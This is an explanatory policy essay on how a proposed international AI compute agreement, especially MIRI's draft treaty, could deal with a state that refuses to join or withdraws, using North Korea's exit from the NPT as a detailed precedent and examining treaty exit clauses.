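# Handling a State That Leaves an International AI Compute Agreement and Builds Anyway

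## What a compute agreement would limit, and what a holdout state is

A compute agreement is a proposed treaty in which states would limit the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train advanced AI systems. Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations over large amounts of data. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several such agreements since 2023, but no states have concluded one. All the proposals face the problem that a country might refuse to join, or join and later leave, and then openly build the systems that the agreement prohibits. Such a country is a holdout state, and the states that join the agreement and keep to it are the coalition.

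In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published one of the more detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains the full text of a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think learning how could take decades.

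### Why the proposals target chips

A model's abilities depend on the algorithms behind it and on how much computation goes into its training. A researcher can carry algorithms across a border on a laptop, but a frontier developer also needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which are physical objects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which rules apply. The practical reason it gives, in a phrase from Girish Sastry and colleagues, is that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

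Few firms can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues in 2025, the American company Nvidia designed the great majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three plants could run the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominated the fast memory that AI chips also need. China had a domestic supply chain that already produced some notable chips. Whether China joins therefore matters a good deal to an agreement's design. A coalition of China, the United States and its allies would control nearly all the choke points, while one without China would face a rival source of supply.

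Inspectors can also count chips, at least in bulk. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably also find sites of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

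Compute is still a proxy for capability, which is what worries the drafters. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The link between more compute and more capable models is an observed regularity, not a law, and some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want thresholds that also use other measures.

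### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft puts the United States and China in charge. They form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members, and every positive decision of the council needs consensus. Beneath it a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the rules. Its director-general can alter the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The main limits are these:

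| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions such as medical uses |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
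| Cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ceiling on training compute is low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The limit on unmonitored clusters also leaves a margin. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists can afford, and would need about two years to complete a prohibited training run.

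Members would have 120 days to bring larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. The Technical Body would track every new chip from the factory to its final site. Chip sales to non-members would be denied by default, while sales between members would normally be allowed.

Limits on hardware alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be trained on a cluster too small to monitor. The draft therefore also restricts research that would markedly improve general-purpose training or cut its cost, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this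 work would continue under supervision, and the rest would stop. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The research restrictions are probably the most contentious part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they take no pleasure in them.

Other designs would restrict much less. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty, under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, for which the paper gives no figure, and development would pause only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The other proposals the paper reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and some reserve larger runs for a joint international laboratory. So what counts as defiance depends on the treaty. A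 government that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP would breach the MIRI draft even under full audit, but it would breach the conditional treaty only if it refused the audits or ignored an order to pause.

### Four kinds of problem state

A member can cheat in secret by declaring most of its chips and running a prohibited project on the rest. Much of the MIRI draft addresses this case, through chip registers, inspectors and cameras in data centres, whistleblower protections and short-notice inspections.

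A state can also decline to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and all three have nuclear weapons. A state that never joins a compute agreement starts with whatever chips it has, and the coalition can refuse to sell it more. In a separate post on states outside the agreement, MIRI expects such a stock to shrink as the chips break down and age. The same post describes harms far less serious than building superintelligence. The outsider might attract researchers from member states, host laboratories that members want to hide, or undercut companies that pay to comply. Members would have to spend money monitoring even a harmless outsider.

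A state that withdraws is more dangerous than one that never joined, because it may have lawfully bought chips and trained engineers while it was a member. North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. To guard against a member building up a chip industry and then leaving, the MIRI draft makes it hard to transfer chip-making equipment, even between members. It also requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and cooperate in disabling its capacity.

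The worst case is that the United States or China withdraws. Either would take a large share of the world's AI chips and many of its best researchers, and would have had a veto over the council's decisions until it left. The coalition's plan for smaller states relies on the combined weight of both powers, so measures that might sway a small or medium-sized country would be much less effective against one of them. The other power might soon leave too. MIRI warns that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a rival's dash for superintelligence.

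A state that openly defies the agreement, whether it left or never joined, needs a different response from one that cheats in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. A camera in a data centre can reveal a prohibited training run, but it cannot stop a government that has already announced the run and sent the inspectors home. Against such a government, the coalition has to rely on denying it chips, on diplomacy and sanctions, and, as a last resort, on what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage and military force.

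A holdout may well defend itself by saying that it is only building a better commercial model, but the draft's definitions count any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A state that never signed could fairly object that, unlike members, it never agreed to that presumption.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control supplies most of the precedents for these proposals, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly hurt the coalition. A would-be nuclear power usually has to build enrichment plants or reactors before it has any weapons material, whereas a state leaving a compute agreement may already own data centres full of working chips. That shortens its breakout time, the time between deciding to build a prohibited system and having one. Scher and colleagues estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if the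 world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they chose not to propose that. Software is also far easier to copy than a bomb. Developers have openly released the weights of many large models (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall them, and a holdout can build on them. AI chips also run services that people use every day, so members want to keep them switched on, and a holdout can describe its purchases as ordinary commerce. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls about threefold every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, and some researchers think compute thresholds would need revision as often as every couple of months.

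The consequences of failure may differ as well. The NPT has survived four nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues do not think a compute agreement could survive even one comparable failure, because they regard a single superintelligence built by a non-member as about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who accepts that premise will accept almost any sacrifice to stop a holdout, while someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous but survivable might settle for slowing the holdout down.

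### The situation in December 2026

No binding international limit on training compute exists. In the United States the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". The text leaves the companies to police themselves and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. In early December the companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments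 caps the size of a training run.

Talks between the United States and China have gone further than either side's public position suggested in September. Just before that month's summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But President Xi urged safeguards at the summit, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November.

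Those guardrails remain unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete detail, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how that would work. This commitment covers only how armed forces use AI, so a state could honour it fully while training models of any size.

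Washington already restricts chips, but it aims the restrictions at China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent's comments in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) show the thinking behind the restrictions. He called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, and said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. The MIRI draft would need the same controls for a different purpose, and China would help apply them.

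### The case for such a regime and the case against

Scher and colleagues, who support an agreement, argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that a country which stops alone merely lets the next one catch up. They put the gap between the United States and China at around six months as of 2025. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach a similar conclusion from self-interest, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that independent auditors could verify limits on frontier development.

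Some opponents think the race is worth winning, which is roughly Bessent's position. Others think companies can manage the danger themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the September accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start". Scher and colleagues also address several objections of principle. One is that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by building defences against it. They reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with engineered diseases, may stay cheaper to mount than to stop. Another is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments new tools of repression. They concede the danger, but think it smaller than the danger of one company or government controlling a superintelligence. That answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near.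 If it is a long way off, people would have to live with the surveillance long before it brought that benefit. Scher and colleagues also admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose losses on industry.

Another objection is that cautious states would give up their advantage and then be overtaken by a less cautious one, and that they might never sign if they expect this. MIRI replies that a coalition that controls the chip supply could detect and disrupt an outsider's project, and that few governments would choose to stay out under those conditions. It cites North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that defies such a norm, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

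## How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons

North Korea is the fullest precedent for a state that leaves an arms-control treaty and then openly builds what it had promised not to build. In the decade before it left the NPT, other governments tried inspections, aid and warnings, with some success. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, but the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions on its nuclear programme until October 2006. The heavy sanctions came only after it had tested a bomb.

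### A gap in the plutonium accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* traces the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in North Korea (the DPRK) to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union helped to build it. From 1979 North Korea built more plants there without help, including a small reactor that began running in 1986. Such a reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. North Korea started building a reprocessing plant around 1987.

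North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The reactors never arrived. Within 18 months of joining, a member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which gives the IAEA the right to inspect its nuclear material. North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late.

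The following month North Korea sent the IAEA an inventory. It listed three reactors that the agency had not officially known about, two of them unfinished, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was the reprocessing plant. One of the unfinished reactors was due for completion in 1995 and could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had, separated in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several operations. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it declared, but the IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

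Inspectors might have answered that question by examining the waste from the reprocessing. American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings of a type usually used to store such waste. North Korea had tried to disguise the buildings with trees and other camouflage, and it refused to let inspectors in, saying that they were military. In February 1993 the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused that too, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT in three months.

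The inspectors had found the deception within a year of arriving, but nobody had a way to make North Korea comply. The IAEA's board declared North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. In Resolution 825, of May 1993, the Council called on North Korea to comply but attached no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. On 11 June, American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the treaty, one day before it would have taken effect.

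Over the next year North Korea allowed only limited inspections, enough to maintain the cameras and seals. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The IAEA cut off most technical aid, and North Korea resigned from the agency, though not from the NPT. On 16 June the United States proposed that the Security Council impose sanctions in increasingly severe steps. North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter, who was in Pyongyang that week to discuss the crisis with North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, brought back a proposal that North Korea would stop reprocessing and keep the inspectors if Washington offered diplomatic recognition, nuclear power technology and a promise not to attack.

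### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. At its centre was an exchange of reactors. North Korea would freeze and later dismantle its own, which were well suited to making plutonium, and an American-led consortium called KEDO would build it two light-water reactors, a type much harder to use for weapons. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea would pay more than half. Both sides' records were mixed, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out in detail:

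| Promise | What had happened by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two unfinished reactors | It kept the freeze for eight years, with IAEA inspectors on site |
| North Korea stores its spent fuel safely and later lets it leave the country | American-funded teams finished sealing the fuel in containers in 2000, but it never left |
| North Korea accepts full inspection before key parts of the new reactors arrive | Inspections of its past activity never began |
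| North Korea keeps to an agreement with the South on a Korea free of nuclear weapons | It secretly pursued uranium enrichment |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008 |
| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | KEDO stopped shipments in November 2002 |
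| Both sides ease trade barriers and move towards diplomatic relations | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000, but the two never exchanged ambassadors |
| The United States gives formal assurances against nuclear threats | Both sides disavowed hostile intent in 2000, but a leaked American review of 2002 listed North Korea as a possible nuclear target |

American critics complained that North Korea was getting modern reactors and free oil for stopping something it should never have started. They also feared that other states would copy it. Fischer thought the United States had in effect accepted not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, in return for an end to further production. The IAEA was unhappy because it would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspect buildings.

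The freeze still kept North Korea from building many more weapons. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without it North Korea might already have had as many as 100. Fischer's figures make that a plausible upper limit. The reactor due in 1995 could have supplied five to ten warheads a year, or 40 to 80 by the end of 2002, and the larger reactor would have added more. But this assumes that North Korea would have finished both on schedule.

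The agreement had two weaknesses that mattered later. First, about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon, holding enough plutonium for several bombs. A compute agreement that switched off a member's AI chips but left them in the country would have the same flaw. Second, the IAEA monitored only the plants that made plutonium. A state can also make bomb material by enriching uranium in centrifuges, which fit into ordinary buildings and are far easier to hide.

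In 2002 American intelligence found that North Korea was seeking enrichment technology. An American delegation raised this in Pyongyang that October and reported that the North Koreans had admitted it. North Korea denied the admission but later acknowledged an enrichment programme, and in 2010 it revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The suspicion was sound, but some officials in Washington also welcomed the chance to end the deal. John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". KEDO announced in November 2002 that it would stop the oil shipments.

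### Thirty days to the exit

Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* describes how quickly North Korea then moved. On 12 December 2002, it told the IAEA that it was restarting the frozen plants, citing the end of the oil shipments. Between 22 and 24 December, its staff cut the agency's seals and disabled the surveillance equipment at the reactor, the spent fuel pond and the reprocessing plant. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

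The treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, and in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the earlier withdrawal. Most observers rejected the argument and dated the exit to 10 April 2003, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). The treaty's members never issued an agreed statement, so North Korea's formal status has stayed ambiguous, and it suffered no practical consequences for making the claim.

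North Korea also denied that it was building a bomb. In its statement of withdrawal, it described its nuclear activities as peaceful and offered to prove this to the United States through separate checks. At the time, the CIA said North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons before the 1994 freeze. The spent fuel held enough plutonium for several more, and with the inspectors gone, North Korea could extract it within months. If a holdout claimed to run only commercial data centres, the coalition would likewise have to judge the claim without inspectors.

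### What the Security Council did before the first test

The Security Council could have acted despite the uncertainty about the withdrawal date. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, pointed out that even if the withdrawal was lawful and immediate, the Council could have declared the situation a threat to peace and ordered binding sanctions. But any of the five permanent members could have vetoed such a resolution.

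The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. A week later the Council passed the case to a group of experts. A diplomat quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) said members needed the experts because they had never seen a case like it. On 9 April, the day before most observers expected North Korea's withdrawal to take effect, the Council met in private. RFE/RL (2003) reported that American officials wanted a formal statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia feared that it would escalate the crisis. The Council's president told journalists afterwards that members were concerned and had no plans for further talks that month.

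Like China and Russia, the United States and South Korea held back from sanctions. In February an American diplomat at the UN said that sanctions were "not an issue right now", and South Korea's president had spoken out against them. Washington wanted North Korea's neighbours to join the negotiations, but North Korea wanted to negotiate only with the United States. The United States was also about to invade Iraq, and the war must have strengthened the argument in Pyongyang for having a bomb. A North Korean commentary at the end of March cited the need to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq".

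More than three years passed before the Council adopted another resolution on North Korea. The 2005 article *NPT Withdrawal* accused the Council of doing nothing and so sending a dangerous message to other states that might want to leave. Diplomacy moved to six-party talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. At the talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programme in return for aid and security guarantees, but the work continued. In July 2006 the Council condemned North Korea's launch of several ballistic missiles and urged the country to return to the talks. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October, three years and nine months after it left the treaty.

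### Sanctions, and an arsenal that kept growing

Five days after the test, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1718* (2006) demanded that North Korea hold no more tests and retract its withdrawal from the NPT. It also embargoed arms, banned some other trade, and imposed asset freezes and travel bans on people involved in the programme. North Korea's ambassador replied that the country would regard growing American pressure as a declaration of war, according to UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*. North Korea had said much the same about sanctions in 1994 and 2003, but it did not attack anyone when the Council imposed them in 2006.

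In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon again, and in July IAEA inspectors confirmed that five facilities had stopped. The sanctions may have helped, but the parties had also agreed to provide energy aid, and North Korea may have felt safer bargaining once it had a bomb. In June 2008 it reportedly declared a stock of 37 kilograms of plutonium. By Fischer's ratio, that would have been enough for about five to seven warheads.

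This second freeze was short. North Korea had the seals removed from the reprocessing plant in September 2008. In April 2009 it launched a rocket, and the Council unanimously approved a statement condemning the launch. DW's *No more talks* reported that North Korea quit the six-party talks within hours. The inspectors left again the same week, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May.

Over the next eight years the Council usually answered a test with stronger sanctions. At first these mostly concerned weapons, cargo inspections and finance. After the fourth test, in January 2016, the Council began to restrict whole sectors of North Korea's economy. It limited the country's coal exports that year and banned them in 2017, along with exports of iron, seafood and textiles. It also capped North Korea's oil imports and told every other country to send North Korean workers home by the end of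 2019.

China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner, enforced the new bans strictly enough to make them effective. South Korean government estimates show North Korea's exports falling by more than 90 percent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018. Later trade figures are a less useful measure of the sanctions' effect because North Korea closed its borders in 2020 to keep out the coronavirus.

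North Korea has not held a nuclear test since its sixth, in September 2017, but it has kept making warheads. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, estimated that North Korea had about 60 in January 2026, up from 50 a year before. Its 2023 estimate was about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). SIPRI thinks North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads, but knows of no public evidence that it has a working one for an intercontinental missile.

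Governments have given other figures. President Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026, and South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, answered with a range of 80 to 120, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). IANS's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that Ahn later said he had taken the range from a private research institute. Part of the disagreement may come from counting material instead of finished warheads, since SIPRI's figure of 90 falls within Ahn's range. The material is also hard to estimate, and independent estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium in early 2025 ranged from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

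### How enforcement decayed

From 2009 a UN Panel of Experts tracked how states and companies broke the sanctions on North Korea. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel disbanded that April. The sanctions remained legally binding, but the UN no longer had a team of investigators reporting on them. Eleven states then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

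MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, years after the 2019 deadline. They earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, roughly two to three times the country's recorded export revenue in 2018. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages, and part of the money pays for weapons.

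The ranges are wide, and the report relies on the members' own information and public sources. But almost all the workers are in China and Russia, which had both voted for the ban. The team estimated that 20,000 to 70,000 were in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, which leaves only about 600 to 1,300 elsewhere. China sent 10,000 to 20,000 workers home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. The report describes a Russian scheme that disguises workers as students, and North Koreans building military drones in Russian factories.

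The team warned 35 governments before publishing and asked those it named to investigate. It has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). In October the United States, Australia and the EU added their own sanctions. The eleven states and the EU welcomed these in a joint statement (Yonhap, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, 2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions would "never work" (Yonhap, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

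### Why it failed

Over three decades other governments used four main levers:

| Lever | When | What it changed | Why it stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1992–2002 and 2007–2009 | Exposed undeclared plutonium and verified two freezes | It needed North Korea's consent, which North Korea twice withdrew |
| Inducement | 1994–2002 and 2005–2009 | Stopped plutonium production for eight years, then again briefly | Secret enrichment, late reactors and the end of the oil; later, the dispute over the 2009 rocket launch |
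| Sanctions | Proposed in 1994, imposed from 2006, much heavier in 2016–2017 | Cut recorded exports by more than 90 percent | North Korea already had the bomb and found other income, and Russia ended UN monitoring |
| Threat of force | Most visibly in early 2003, when 24 American bombers went on alert | No visible effect on the programme | A war would have endangered Seoul, and Washington said it had no plan to invade |

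A common explanation is that sanctions came too late. The timing supports this, since the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for 13 years after the IAEA first reported a breach, and did not impose the harshest ones until North Korea had tested at least four bombs. In June 1994, North Korea also offered a freeze within days of the American proposal for sanctions. But Jimmy Carter had gone to Pyongyang to talk, and North Korea got generous terms for the freeze, so nobody can say how much the threat of sanctions contributed. The trade collapse of 2017 and 2018 also suggests that North Korea's leaders will accept very large losses to keep their weapons. It is unknown whether they would have accepted such losses in 2003, when they had perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium and no successful test.

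Others blame Chinese and Russian protection, which explains much of the delay in imposing sanctions and most of their weakening since 2024. It does not explain the years in between well, because both countries voted for every round of UN sanctions from 2006 to 2017, and the 2017 bans could not have cut trade so sharply without China. Whether the two countries protected North Korea depended on their other interests. Russia helped tighten the sanctions in 2017, but in 2024, when it was getting military help from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. A compute agreement led by the United States and China might begin with both united against a smaller holdout, but that unity might not last.

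North Korea could also hurt its neighbour long before it had a bomb. Some of its forces were only 30 miles from Seoul and could quickly have shelled civilian areas, according to an American assessment summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). This is probably the main reason nobody attacked Yongbyon. The threat to Seoul may also have discouraged sanctions, since North Korea kept saying it would treat them as an act of war. Its ambassador said so again on the day it announced its exit, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003). Some holdouts from an AI compute agreement would lack a deterrent like this, but the United States, China and any smaller state with nuclear weapons would have a far stronger one.

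The last explanation is that both sides broke their promises. North Korea hid plutonium before the United States had promised it anything, so American bad faith cannot explain how the programme began. It does help explain why the deal collapsed in 2002. The promised reactors were years late, relations had barely improved, and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". When the enrichment programme came to light, it was probably still years from producing a bomb, whereas the fuel rods at Yongbyon were ready for reprocessing. Washington could have kept the plutonium freeze going while it argued about the uranium. Instead KEDO cut off the oil, and within two months North Korea had broken the seals, expelled the inspectors and declared itself out of the treaty.

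## Setting the terms of exit before anyone leaves

When North Korea left the NPT, it kept its reactor, spent fuel and trained engineers, and the treaty's exit clause did not require it to give them up. A compute agreement could be stricter, but only if its members settle the terms early. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) compares drafting exit clauses to discussing divorce before a wedding. A state that wants chips, markets or security from the others may accept conditions when joining that it would never accept when leaving. These conditions can be legal, such as a long notice period, or physical, such as chips that stop working without the other members' approval.

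### The exit clauses of the NPT and the MIRI draft

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The drafters took most of this wording from the 1963 treaty that banned above-ground nuclear tests (Nielsen and Simpson 2004), but added that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and explain what the events were. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) therefore call the right to withdraw qualified. But the state decides for itself whether the events justify leaving, and the treaty does not say what happens if its reasons are poor.

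Article XV of the MIRI draft borrows the same test and attaches much heavier duties to it:

| | NPT, Article X | MIRI draft, Article XV |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | "Extraordinary events", as judged by the state itself | The same |
| Notice | Three months, to all members and the Security Council | Twelve months, to the Coalition Technical Body |
| Explanation | Written statement of the events | None required |
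| Chips, materials and equipment | No duty to return or disable anything | The state sends its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking tools abroad, or permanently disables them, under supervision |
| Position after exit | IAEA inspection rights lapse | Members may still take protective actions if the state pursues superintelligence |

Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for the duty to disarm before leaving. A state planning to build superintelligence will not ship its chips abroad first, but the duty is still useful because it makes the dispute happen earlier. For twelve months the state remains a member, inspectors keep their right of access, and refusing to disable a cluster is a clear breach. Such a refusal would show the coalition what the state intended before any prohibited training run.

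Scher and colleagues' precedent for acting against a former member, Resolution 1718 on North Korea, is weak. The Security Council imposed sanctions but did not authorize military action, and its authority came from the UN Charter, which bound North Korea whether or not it belonged to the NPT. A coalition acting without the Council would need another legal basis.

A notice period shorter than twelve months is also defensible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, because if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up with the members, they would need to leave quickly to stay ahead. Finke bases the figure on construction times. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre should take twelve. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of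 the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined in *Exit, No Exit*.

But a state planning to hold out could use the same clause. It could give notice on the day it started building a data centre and be free of the limits by the time the centre opened. The MIRI draft would make it wait another eight months, with inspectors in the country.

### What the law of treaties adds

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules for leaving a treaty. A state may withdraw only as the treaty or the Convention allows. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Drafters could therefore try to make exit unlawful by leaving the clause out and recording that they did so deliberately. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance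 of developing frontier AI.

A state bound by such a treaty might still argue under Article 62 that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the argument could apply if an outsider was about to overtake the members. This would be hard to argue, because Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and parties that wrote rules about dangerous outsiders into their treaty have foreseen this one.

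Under Article 44 of the Convention, a state that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty, so a government that objected only to the research restrictions would also lose its access to members' chips.

A state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*). A twelve-month notice period therefore has legal value even against a state that ignores it, because the other members can later pursue every prohibited training run in that period as a breach. Article 43 also preserves any duty the state has under international law apart from the treaty, but no such duty currently limits AI training.

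Treaties can create obligations that outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves. A compute agreement could likewise keep inspectors in data centres that a state equipped while it was a member. Such terms would not bind a state that never joined, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a non-member without its consent.

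### Why governments never reformed the NPT's exit terms

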